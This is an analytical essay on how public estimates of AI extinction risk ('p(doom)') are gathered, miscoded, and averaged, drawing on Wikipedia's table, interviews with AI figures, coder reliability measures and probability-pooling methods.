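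The view counts that Zeteo reproduced offer some evidence about the fifth stage. Hubinger's post, which said "more than 10%", had 40.2 million views, while Jason Wolfe's, which gave no probability, had 506,000. "I don't know" is hard to put in a headline, which may explain part of the difference, but Hubinger was also more senior and posted about three hours earlier.

Selecting people by notability could skew a list's estimates in either direction. It favors chief executives, who are often vague, but also people such as Yudkowsky who are famous largely for warning about extinction. Journalists who quote a list then make their own selection from it. Shendruk printed the figures of Altman, Amodei, Musk, Hendrycks and Yudkowsky under the heading "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)", but not those of LeCun and Andreessen, which are two of the lowest on Wikipedia.

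Small differences at each stage can add up to a large one. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the risk at 40% and 900 put it at 2%. Their mean is 5.8% and their median is 2%. Now suppose that at each of the six stages, a worried researcher is 1.5 times as likely to get through as an unworried one. Over all six, the advantage is:

1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4

Worried people are outnumbered nine to one in the population, but they outnumber the others on the list by about 11.4 to 9. The list's mean is about 23% and its median is 40%, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. If two of the six stages favored the unworried by the same factor instead, the worried group's overall advantage would shrink to 1.5², or 2.25. They would then make up a fifth of the list, and its mean would be 9.6%. Nobody has measured the real factors, so we can't infer the population's estimates from a list.

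### Declining to give a number

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, argues against giving any number. Gold says most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's alignment science lead will take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has the track record to justify that. People who accept this argument won't give a number, so lists of estimates will omit them however worried they are.

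Some people who expect catastrophe also refuse to give a number. Yudkowsky, for example, calls a single unconditional figure defeatist, yet Wikipedia, PauseAI and Shendruk all list one for him. Others, like Wolfe, refuse because they don't know. This is a guess, but most people who refuse are probably skeptics, because someone who rejects the whole idea has little reason to put a number on it. If so, the listed estimates are too high overall. A survey organizer can count how many people skipped the question, but most lists don't record refusals.

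People who decline to give an estimate in one setting may still have one. Lina Khan, for example, gave her 15% only when pressed, and she would probably not be on any list if the interviewer had been less persistent.

### Employers, audiences and other people's numbers

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind explained in an online discussion why this happens at large companies. Staff can talk to journalists only while the company trusts them to avoid embarrassing headlines, press officers often demand the right to edit a podcast before release, and someone who kept giving inflammatory interviews against instructions might lose their job. He thought listeners should assume that anyone who represents a large company in public is not fully speaking their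 mind.

This pressure probably lowers the figures that worried employees give in public, but it may have the opposite effect on some of their colleagues. Anna Wang said that fear was common among her peers at Anthropic, and an employee there who thinks the danger is tiny might be uncomfortable saying so to people who are very worried about it.

Few employees speak for themselves, as a July 2026 statement on pacing AI development suggests. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories, records 1,134 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies as of July 28. Of these signatories, 267 (almost a quarter) were anonymous, and only 70 (about 6%) had left a public comment. Publishing a probability of human extinction under your own name is much harder than signing a statement someone else wrote, so people who publish one are likely to be unusual even among the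 worried.

The estimate people give also depends on their audience. A guest who says 0.01% on a safety podcast can expect a long argument, and a senator who says 60% can expect to have to defend it at the next election. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a commenter worried that p(doom) could become a measure of "mood-affiliation", with people choosing a number to show which camp they belong to.

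Even someone with no audience to please has probably heard other people's figures. In a classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, although everyone could see that the wheel was irrelevant. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Hinton's 10–20% is much more reasonable to consider than the result of a wheel spin, so it may influence people's estimates more.

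In Wikipedia's table, 11 of the 39 entries are 10% or a range with 10% at one end. Anchoring on other people's estimates would produce this pattern, but so would people independently choosing 10% as a round number for "unlikely, but still alarming". A researcher could test the two explanations by asking people who have never heard anyone's p(doom), though by late 2026 it would be hard to find such people who also know much about AI.

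Aird tried to reduce anchoring by offering readers a blank spreadsheet for their own estimates before he linked to anyone else's. He also hoped that varied estimates would anchor readers in different directions, so that the effects would partly cancel out. This cancelling depends on a balanced collection, and Aird warned that people who publish such estimates tend to be especially concerned about existential risk.

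### Whether company interest explains the warnings

Employers can also have reasons to encourage talk of doom. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Alexander describes three versions of the accusation. Companies might talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from harms AI is already causing, or to persuade governments that only a few big companies can be trusted with AI.

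Alexander considers all three "clearly false". His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as concerned. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, Bengio, and people who gave up jobs or money to speak out. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI. The survey is the better evidence, because people who resign in protest are worried almost by definition. They show that the fear can be sincere but not how common it is.

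His second argument is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei didn't work in technology. This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell Claude. It doesn't rule out that his current position affects how he words his warnings or which parts he stresses.

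Alexander also thinks that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". In a comparison from Axios, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Few passengers would think better of the aircraft after hearing that. Other people with much to gain from AI also say the opposite. Alexander notes that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, and the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia have mostly played the danger down. So a financial interest in AI doesn't reliably raise a person's p(doom), and it might more often lower it.

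Lennard (2026) disagrees in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws public attention away from data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get "incredibly rich". Shendruk also thinks someone very likely benefits from the hype, and points to the AI Incident Database, which has collected over 1,600 reports of harms and near misses. In one, scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

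An honest warning can distract people just as a cynical one can, so sincerity doesn't fully answer Lennard and Shendruk. But their argument depends on attention to extinction reducing attention to other harms, and the events of September 2026 provide little evidence that it does. According to Axios, Americans had already soured on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centers, and nothing suggests that they stopped caring about these when they heard Hubinger's figure.

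The dispute is a reason for anyone compiling a list to record each person's employer and financial interests, whether their estimate is low or high, but not a reason to remove anyone.

### What a real sample would need

To learn what a population thinks from some of its members, a researcher needs a sampling frame, a list of everyone in the population made without regard to their opinions. The researcher can then contact all of them or choose some at random. Nobody has a frame for "people with a p(doom)", so adding another 39 rows to Wikipedia's table would only add more of the people who get through the six stages, and wouldn't make the table representative.

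Researchers with papers at a particular conference can be sampled at random because the organizers publish their names, which gives a survey team a list to draw from (a sampling frame). Suppose a team wants to know what share of the researchers with papers at one year's NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, see at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The team first merges duplicate entries, so that someone with five papers is no more likely to be selected than someone with one. It then draws 1,000 names at random and sends each person the same question, in an invitation that doesn't mention doom. It reminds those who don't reply, and separately counts those who refuse or answer "don't know".

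Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 people, 400 answer, and 180 of those give a P(doom) of at least 10%. The share is 45%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, but that margin covers only random sampling error. If none of the 600 who didn't answer would have given 10% or more, the true share among the 1,000 is 18%, and if all of them would have, it is 78%. Researchers can narrow this range by comparing respondents with nonrespondents on facts they can look up, such as country and employer, and by paying a small random sample of nonrespondents enough to get a reply.

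AI Impacts' surveys start from a defined list of people to invite, so Grace could estimate how much the 85% who did not respond might matter. The same estimate isn't possible for Wikipedia's table of P(doom) values, because nobody knows who is missing from it.

Even a perfect survey of conference authors would leave out philosophers, officials, and any company researchers who no longer publish. To sample company researchers, an outside team would need the companies' permission to use their staff directories. Employees would also need to trust that their bosses would never see their answers.

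## Turning loose statements into coded ranges

Coding a statement means recording it in fixed categories, such as the outcome and the time horizon. The written rules for doing this are called a codebook. Two coders who follow it should record the same statement in the same way, and anyone who disputes an entry can see which rule led to it. Coding can show which estimates answer the same question, and how much of each entry came from the speaker rather than an editor. It can't make a list of informal estimates representative, because it can't add the people who are missing from the list.

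Interval coding suits p(doom) best. The coder records the lowest and highest values that fit a statement, so "somewhere from 5% to 50%" is entered as 5% and 50%. Entering the midpoint, 27.5%, would credit the speaker with an estimate they didn't give.

### Six steps

Elon Musk's estimate is a convenient first example because he also gave a time frame. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, reproduces a March 2025 exchange in which US senator Ted Cruz asked Musk how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Musk said "20% likely, maybe 10%", and when Cruz asked about the time frame, he said 5 to 10 years. A coder could code this exchange in six steps.

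1. Copy the exact words, along with the question that prompted them, and save a link to the earliest source. Musk never mentioned extinction himself, so the outcome comes entirely from Cruz's question.
2. Confirm who spoke and when. ControlAI's page is secondhand, so the coder looks for a recording. The date to enter is March 2025, not the day the coder found the page.
3. Code the outcome, AI's role in it, the horizon, the condition and the kind of belief, and enter "not stated" for anything the speaker left out. Musk's outcome is extinction, robots do the killing, and the horizon ends between March 2030 and March 2035. He stated no condition and didn't say whether he had adjusted for other people's views.
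4. Record the lowest and highest values, here 10% and 20%.
5. Record why there are two values. Musk may have been unsure, or he may have corrected himself halfway through the sentence. Either way, both numbers answer the same question.
6. Note the coder's confidence in each entry, with a reason. Confidence in Musk's percentages is high. For the horizon it is only medium, because he may have meant that robots will be capable of annihilating us in 5 to 10 years, not that they will have done it by then.

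Axios' list of September 2026 gave no period for Musk's figure, but a coder who goes back to this exchange can supply one.

"Not stated" will be the most common entry in some columns, and coders have to leave it there rather than guess. Assuming that every speaker means an existential catastrophe would usually be correct, but it would make the column useless for checking whether people give different percentages because they have different outcomes in mind. It also helps if a second coder reads the statement with the percentage covered, since a coder who sees a very high number might assume the speaker meant something milder than extinction.

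### "Over", "about" and "between"

Under these rules, Hubinger's "over 10%" becomes 10–100%. The ceiling stays at 100% because any lower one would be the coder's guess, even though a person who believed 90% would probably not say "over 10%". A coder might cap the range at 20%, for example, on the theory that Hubinger thinks in small risks. That theory would be wrong, since Wright reports that Hubinger had previously put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. The two figures don't conflict, because an existential catastrophe at any time covers more than extinction within ten years.

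The coder records "less than 1%" as 0–1%, and "over 0%" as anything above 0% and up to 100%. For "about 10%", the coder enters 10% as both the lowest and the highest value and marks it as approximate. Widening it to 5–15% would add a precise margin the speaker never gave.

Stated ranges are harder to code because people mean different things by them. Wikipedia's table gives 5–50% for Shane Legg, Scott Aaronson and Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023. Legg gave both numbers after saying "I don't know". According to Wright, Shear said he oscillates between them. Aaronson's estimate depends on what counts as doom.

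Legg's range expresses uncertainty about one outcome, so anyone collecting estimates of extinction can use all of it, but Aaronson's covers several outcomes. He might give 5% for the strictest definition and 50% for the loosest, and be fairly sure of both. Reading his range as uncertainty about extinction could overstate both his uncertainty and the probability he assigns to it. If a speaker explains which number belongs to which definition, the coder should make a separate row for each. Aaronson doesn't explain this in his footnote, so the coder records his outcome as "several" and leaves his row out of any comparison limited to extinction.

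An editor can also create a range that the speaker never gave. Wikipedia's row for Roman Yampolskiy lists 99.9%–99.999999% without indicating that the figures come from two separate statements. The lower figure comes from a June 2024 article and covers the next 100 years, while the higher one comes from a March 2024 post and has no stated period. The difference is larger than it looks, because the first figure leaves humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance and the second a 1 in 100 million chance.

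### Words such as "unlikely"

Intelligence agencies ran into the problem of verbal probabilities long before anyone used the term p(doom). In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

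In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent proposed fixed numerical ranges for phrases that express likelihood. "Probably not" would mean 20–40%, and "almost certainly not" would mean 2–12%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "unlikely" as 0–33% and "very unlikely" as 0–10%. Lina Khan's p(doom) of 15% would be "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but it falls between these two categories of Kent's.

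Readers don't necessarily follow a published scale. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. For both "very unlikely" and "very likely", their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 study covering 24 countries. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

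Most people who discuss p(doom) have never agreed to a scale that assigns numbers to words such as "likely", so a coder has to interpret those words as any other reader would. The coder should therefore record the word and leave the lowest and highest values blank, unless the speaker says what the word means. A researcher who needs numbers can add them in a separate column that names the scale, so that readers don't mistake them for the speaker's own.

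Guessing a number from a loose statement could produce a large error. According to ControlAI, Paul Christiano wrote in June 2022 that powerful AI systems had "a good chance" of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. Many readers would take that to mean at least 50%, but ten months later he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He may have become less worried in between, or he may have meant 22% all along.

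A few phrases imply a numerical range. In July 2023, Dan Hendrycks said that without much international coordination, it would be "more likely than not that we go extinct". This is coded as 50–100%, conditional on little international coordination.

### Comparisons and jokes

Wikipedia lists Yann LeCun's p(doom) as under 0.01%, with a footnote that quotes the comparison "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". Converting that comparison into a number requires an estimate of the asteroid risk. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million per century, or 0.0001%. By that estimate, the listed ceiling is 100 times too high for one century, but about right for 10,000 years at the same rate. The comparison doesn't specify a period, and LeCun may not have had a number in mind.

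LeCun has also used a looser comparison. Scribner quotes him as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who sees a 5% chance of nuclear holocaust could say that and still put doom at 0.5%, which is 50 times the figure on Wikipedia. Unless the speaker also gives a probability for the other event, it is safest to code either comparison with a lowest value of 0% and no highest value. Very little information is lost, since readers can still see from the quotation that LeCun considers the risk tiny.

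The software engineer Grady Booch compared his p(doom) to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would spontaneously move to one corner and suffocate him. The comparison is a joke, but the event's physical probability is so close to zero that Wikipedia's "c. 0%" is a fair way to code it.

Sam Altman's best-known joke is much harder to code. In 2015, he said that AI would "probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. A copy of Wikipedia's table from around June 2025 gives him a p(doom) of over 50% based on this remark. Its citation quotes a CNN article that left out the part about great companies, so a reader who checked the reference would have had little reason to suspect a joke. A coder should record the whole sentence, mark it as a possible joke and enter no numbers. Omitting the remark would be a mistake because a joke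 can express a real belief, and Altman had written earlier that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

### Several numbers from one person

Each statement should get its own row, even when one person has made several. Hinton's two figures, for example, belong in separate rows because they reflect different kinds of belief. Researchers can then choose among the rows using a rule they set before looking at the numbers, such as "the latest estimate of extinction".

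People also report estimates that aren't their own. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in August 2024 that the companies think there is "maybe a 5 or 10% chance" of losing control and facing extinction. A search for percentages near Russell's name would wrongly record this as his own p(doom). The coder should list the companies as holding the belief and Russell as reporting it, and mark the entry as low confidence, because the companies may not have said this themselves.

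### Checking the lists against the originals

The table shows how these rules change eight people's published entries. The entries in the second column come from Wikipedia, except Pichai's, which comes from the podcast search summary of April 2026.

| Person | Published entry | What the person said | Coded range | Outcome | Horizon and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | less likely than an asteroid wiping us out | 0% to not stated | extinction | not stated |
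| Sam Altman | over 0% | "Big enough to take seriously" | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | under 10% or over 90% is too confident | 10–90%, inferred | AI takeover | if transformative AI comes very soon |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25%, dated 2025 | 10–25% in 2023, 25% in 2025 | two rows: 10–25% and 25% | catastrophe for civilization; things go "really, really badly" | not stated |
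| Shane Legg | 5–50%, dated 2025 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", in 2011 | 5–50% | extinction | within a year of human-level AI, perhaps "badly done" |
| Lex Fridman | 10% | "about 10%" | 10%, approximate | destruction of human civilization | not stated |
| Sundar Pichai | about 10% | no number | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | ">10% within the next decade" | 10–100% | extinction | until September 2036 |

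Altman described the risk as big enough to take seriously, so coding his estimate as "over 0%" is accurate. But that range excludes only zero, and it omits his one comment on the size of the risk. The comment can't be turned into a higher minimum, because some people would take a 1% risk seriously and others a 0.01% risk. Wright quotes Altman as saying he has "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)", which is a good reason to leave the cell blank.

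In an August 2022 post, Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagined that someone develops transformative AI very soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. He wrote that he didn't have "much sympathy for someone who's highly confident" about whether an AI takeover would follow, and he set the limits of reasonable confidence at 10% and 90%. He was describing other people's views, but his own estimate presumably lay between those limits, since he would otherwise hold a view he had just called overconfident. The coder can enter 10–90% as a low-confidence inference. But Wikipedia lists the range as his p(doom), so readers may think he tried to estimate the probability himself and couldn't narrow it further.

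Amodei gave his 10–25% as a single range, though it looks like two statements joined together. ControlAI quotes him in October 2023 as giving a 10–25% chance of things going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted the same words that month. Wikipedia's row misdates the range to September 17, 2025, and cites Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), in which he gives only 25%.

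Axios made the opposite mistake by reporting that Amodei had given a figure of 25% in the past, which left out the lower end of his range. He gave a third answer in July 2023, when he told Fortune (2023) that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". Recorded in separate rows, the three statements suggest that he may have become more worried, because by 2025 he was at the top of his earlier range. But this is weak evidence, since things can "go wrong" without going catastrophically wrong for civilization. In 2025, he also gave a 75% chance to things going "really, really well", which leaves no probability for a future that is merely all right, so he was probably speaking loosely.

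Legg's row gives the date when an editor retrieved the 2011 interview, rather than the date of the interview itself. The original interview also includes a condition that most copies leave out. The interviewer asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI" and added a formula with "badly done AI" after the vertical bar, which marks it as a condition. Legg may have answered on that assumption, or he may have ignored it and considered human-level AI in general. ControlAI quotes his answer at length but summarizes the question as one about the consequences of AI, so its readers can't see the ambiguity.

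The 10% in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* is Fridman's own estimate, which he gives while asking Pichai for his. Pichai doesn't give a number. He says that if p(doom) is high, humanity will at some point unite to lower it, so he is optimistic even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Under the codebook, he gives two verbal estimates, a high one if people don't respond and a much lower one overall.

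Two published versions of that answer lost the distinction. In the transcript, Pichai says the underlying risk is high, "but I have a lot of faith in humanity". ControlAI ends the quotation just before the "but". Axios puts a "but" earlier, between his optimism and the risk, and also ends with the risk. Both versions omit his hopeful conclusion, so the answer reads as a warning.

The podcast summary that attributed a 10% estimate to Pichai may contain a second error of the same kind. It lists Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo at around 20%, but Wright reports 70% for Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo may have been answering a different question, but a coder should check the recording before entering 20%.

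### How Hubinger's decade became 2030

People began to misquote Hubinger's post within days, though it was short and public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), published the morning after the post, quotes him correctly but opens by reporting that three Anthropic researchers warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". Only Coxon had given that deadline. Hubinger had said "within the next decade", and the third researcher, Samuel Marks, had said "in the next few years" and had included outcomes about as bad as extinction.

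A day later, the headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, changed Coxon's "end of the decade" to 2030, which was a reasonable paraphrase. By September 21, Shendruk and The Irish Times had both attached 2030 to the 10%. The Irish Times' headline also dropped "more than", although its summary nearly restored it by putting the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent".

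Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) also wrongly described Hubinger as a former Anthropic researcher, presumably because it confused him with Coxon. The error matters to anyone who records employers and conflicts of interest, because current employees and those who have resigned face different pressures.

These changes are small, but together they produce a different forecast. A coder working from the original would enter 10–100% by September 2036, attributed to a current employee, while one who relied on later articles might enter exactly 10% by 2030, attributed to a former employee.

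Corrections can also mislead. The 2025 copy of Wikipedia's table lists Altman at over 50% and both Bengio and Karnofsky at 50%. By December 2026, the same table listed the three at over 0%, 20% and 10–90%, respectively. Editors had replaced Altman's joke with a later remark, and both of Bengio's figures seem to come from the same 2023 interview, in which the 50% was only one of the inputs to his 20%. A reader comparing the two versions might mistake these edits for evidence that Altman and Bengio had become far less worried. A codebook should therefore require a log that separates changes in what a person said from changes in how somebody recorded it.

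### When coders disagree

Two coders working separately will sometimes code the same statement differently. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of statements they code alike, but this can overstate how reliable their coding is. If nearly every statement is about extinction, two coders who always enter "extinction" without reading anything will agree perfectly.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

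α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Suppose two coders sort ten statements into "extinction" and "wider", where "wider" means any outcome that people might survive. They agree on "extinction" for five statements and "wider" for three, and disagree on the other two. The observed disagreement is 2 out of 10, or 0.2.

To find the expected disagreement, put all 20 of their codes into one bag. Each agreed statement contributes two identical codes, and each disputed one contributes one of each kind. That makes 12 codes for "extinction" and 8 for "wider". Now draw two codes at random without putting the first one back. The chance that they differ is:

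2 × (12/20) × (8/19) ≈ 0.505

Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.505, or about 0.60, which means the coders disagreed about 40% as often as random pairs of codes would have. An alpha of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean they did no better than chance. An alpha of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of the codes are correct, or that the coders agreed 60% of the time (they agreed on eight statements out of ten).

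Krippendorff recommends relying on codes only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. By that standard, these coders aren't ready to classify a full list. But ten statements are too few to be sure. Alpha would have been about 0.8 if the coders had disagreed about one statement instead of two, and about 0.4 if they had disagreed about three.

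Alpha can also be low when coders agree on most statements. If two coders both code nine statements as "extinction" and disagree about the tenth, they agree 90% of the time, but alpha is exactly 0. Only one of their 20 codes is "wider", so there is no evidence that they can tell the two categories apart. The remedy is to test them on a set with plenty of statements from each category.

The statements that coders disagree on are often more useful than the agreement score. Fridman, for example, said doom meant that AI might "destroy all of human civilization". One coder might read this as everyone dying, while another points out that people could outlive their civilization. The codebook then needs a rule, such as coding the end of civilization as "wider" unless the speaker says that everyone dies. The coders should test the new rule on statements they haven't coded, because they already know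 the answers to the old ones.

For percentages, researchers usually calculate alpha from squared differences, so big disagreements count for much more than small ones. If one coder enters 10%, the squared difference is 4 when the other enters 12% and 1,600 when the other enters 50%.

Coders can reach an alpha of 1 and still be wrong. Two coders who copied Legg's date from Wikipedia would agree on 2025 and both be wrong by 14 years, so each coder has to start from the original source.

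### Language models as coders

A language model is an attractive coder because it could read every episode of every AI podcast in the time a person takes to code a few. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well models code p(doom) statements, but related research gives some idea of what to check.

Belém and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten models to translate phrases such as "highly unlikely" into numbers that reflected how sure a speaker was. Seven did this roughly as people do. But the models' numbers depended much more than people's did on whether the speaker's statement was true, which should have made no difference. Today's models are far more capable, so the size of the effect may have changed. It is still worth testing for, because a model whose own estimate of existential risk is around 10% might code somebody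 else's "unlikely" as 10%.

Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested 18 models on 37 coding tasks from published social science studies. They found that even with the best models of the time, researchers would have reached a wrong conclusion about roughly one hypothesis in three. Results depended on choices such as the model and the wording of the prompt. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most striking result can therefore mislead readers without changing any codes by hand. Choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results prevents this kind of selection, but the model can still make coding errors.

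For p(doom), it would be sensible to have the model code every statement and a person independently code a random sample, then calculate alpha separately for each category, such as outcome and horizon. A model might be excellent at finding percentages but poor at noticing conditions, and a single overall score would hide this. The model should also quote the words that support each entry, so that a simple program can check that they appear in the source.

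That check would catch an invented quotation but not a real one credited to the wrong person. In the transcript, the interviewer says "my p(doom) is about 10%" immediately before Pichai answers. A test set for model coders should include this interview, along with Altman's joke and Karnofsky's limits, because people have already miscoded all three.

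## Comparing and averaging coded estimates

A list of ranges gives a lowest and a highest possible average rather than a single one. The lowest is the average of the bottoms of the ranges, and the highest is the average of the tops. If people's real estimates lie within their ranges, the real average lies between these two.

### Bounds for Wikipedia's list

This calculation uses the 39 entries in Wikipedia's table on December 5, 2026, as published, without a coder's corrections. It extends open-ended entries to the end of the scale, so Max Tegmark's "over 90%" becomes 90–100% and Sam Altman's "over 0%" becomes 0–100%. Grady Booch's "about 0%" counts as 0%. Hinton's row contains two figures, and the calculation uses his all-things-considered estimate of 10–20%.

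The 39 lowest values add up to 1,152.9 and the 39 highest to about 1,863.0, which gives the bounds on the mean:

1,152.9 ÷ 39 ≈ 29.6%

1,863.0 ÷ 39 ≈ 47.8%

The median is the 20th of the 39 values in ascending order. If each estimate takes its lowest value, 15 are 5% or less and the next eight are 10%, so the median is 10%. If each takes its highest value, 18 are 25% or less and the next six are 50%, so the median is 50%. The median could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

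Eight people account for over four fifths of the gap between the two means: Altman, Hassabis, Hubinger, Karnofsky, Leike, Aaronson, Legg and Shear. Leaving out Altman and Hassabis, who never gave a number, narrows the range for the mean to 31.2–44.9% but doesn't narrow the range for the median. Using Hinton's "over 50%" instead of his 10–20% would change the range for the mean to 30.6–49.8% and would also leave the median unchanged.

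Counting the people at or above a threshold often gives a clearer answer than averaging their estimates. Of the 39 people on the list, between 24 and 33 are at 10% or higher, and between 10 and 15 are above 50%. So most are at 10% or higher, and fewer than half are above 50%, wherever each person falls within their range.

These bounds account only for uncertainty about where each person stands within their range. They ignore differences in outcome, time horizon and condition. Irving's 50% assumes that someone creates superintelligence, while Hubinger's estimate is unconditional and covers ten years, so even an exact mean of the two wouldn't be the probability of any particular event. Only Hubinger and the software engineer known as 15, who founded the voice website 15.ai, have entries whose footnotes specify both human extinction and a calendar deadline. Because the list isn't a sample,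 its mean of about 30–48% summarizes only its 39 rows and can't be generalized to experts as a group.

### What midpoints hide

Replacing each range with its midpoint produces a mean of 38.7% and a median of 27.5%. Nobody on the list gave 27.5% as an estimate. It is the midpoint of 5–50%, the range listed for Aaronson, Legg and Shear, and it became the median because those three fall in the middle when the entries are ranked.

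Using midpoints also puts seven people at exactly 50%. Three of them, Christiano, Irving and Mostaque, have 50% in their rows. The others are Altman and Hassabis, who gave no number, and Karnofsky and Leike, whose ranges run from 10% to 90%. Leike's range came from his interviewer, who guessed "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" in an exchange quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*. Leike replied that he would probably give the same range. The midpoint method turns Hubinger's "over 10%" into 55%.

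A researcher who needs one number per person can run the analysis three times, using the lowest value, the midpoint and the highest value of each person's range, and report only the conclusions that hold all three times. For example, the researcher could report that most people on the list have estimates of 10% or higher, but not that the average is above a third, because that is true of the midpoints but not of the lowest values.

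### Pooling 1%, 10% and 90%

Exact estimates can also be averaged in several ways. Suppose three people answer the same question with 1%, 10% and 90%. The right-hand column shows the averages if the most optimistic person answers 0.01% instead.

| Pooling rule | 1%, 10%, 90% | 0.01%, 10%, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 33.7% | 33.3% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 17.8% | 4.4% |

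The geometric mean of odds takes a few steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 1%, 10% and 90% become 1/99, 1/9 and 9. Multiply them together and take the cube root, because there are three people:

(1/99 × 1/9 × 9)^(1/3) = (1/99)^(1/3) ≈ 0.216

Then convert the odds back into a probability:

0.216 ÷ (1 + 0.216) ≈ 17.8%

This is also called logarithmic pooling, because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

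The median uses only the order of the answers. It suits a survey organizer who wants to describe a typical respondent without a few careless answers distorting the result, and AI Impacts reports medians for its headline questions. But the median is a poor guide to how much danger the group sees as a whole. If the middle answer is 10%, the median stays at 10% even when one respondent moves from 90% to 11%.

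*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each of several rules gives the correct probability. The arithmetic mean is correct when each number is the probability under a different case and only one case is true. For example, if the three people hold incompatible theories about how AI will develop, a listener who gives each theory a one-third chance of being right should put the risk at 33.7%.

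The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. In one of its examples, a person hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%.

The choice between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds can greatly change the combined estimate. Suppose one surveyor says a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in a trillion. The arithmetic mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about one in a million. Most people would sleep elsewhere, because the second surveyor has probably overlooked something. But extreme confidence is sometimes justified. If one friend has seen how a coin landed and another hasn't, the first deserves nearly all the weight, but the arithmetic mean gives them only half.

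The main attraction of logarithmic pooling is that it takes experts seriously when they assign a low probability, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) adds that the method can be understood as averaging the experts' evidence, and that it has performed very well on real forecasts. One of the studies it cites, by Ville Satopää and colleagues, pooled the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions about geopolitics. The correct answers were known by the time of the study, so the researchers could check which pooling rule came closest, which nobody can do for forecasts of extinction.

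Logarithmic pooling is also externally Bayesian. If everyone agrees on how strong a new piece of evidence is, updating each person's estimate before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled estimate. Suppose a discovery doubles everyone's odds of doom. Under logarithmic pooling, the pooled estimate rises from 17.8% to 30.2% either way. Under the arithmetic mean, it rises to 38.3% if the three people update first, but to 50.4% if we double the odds of their average.

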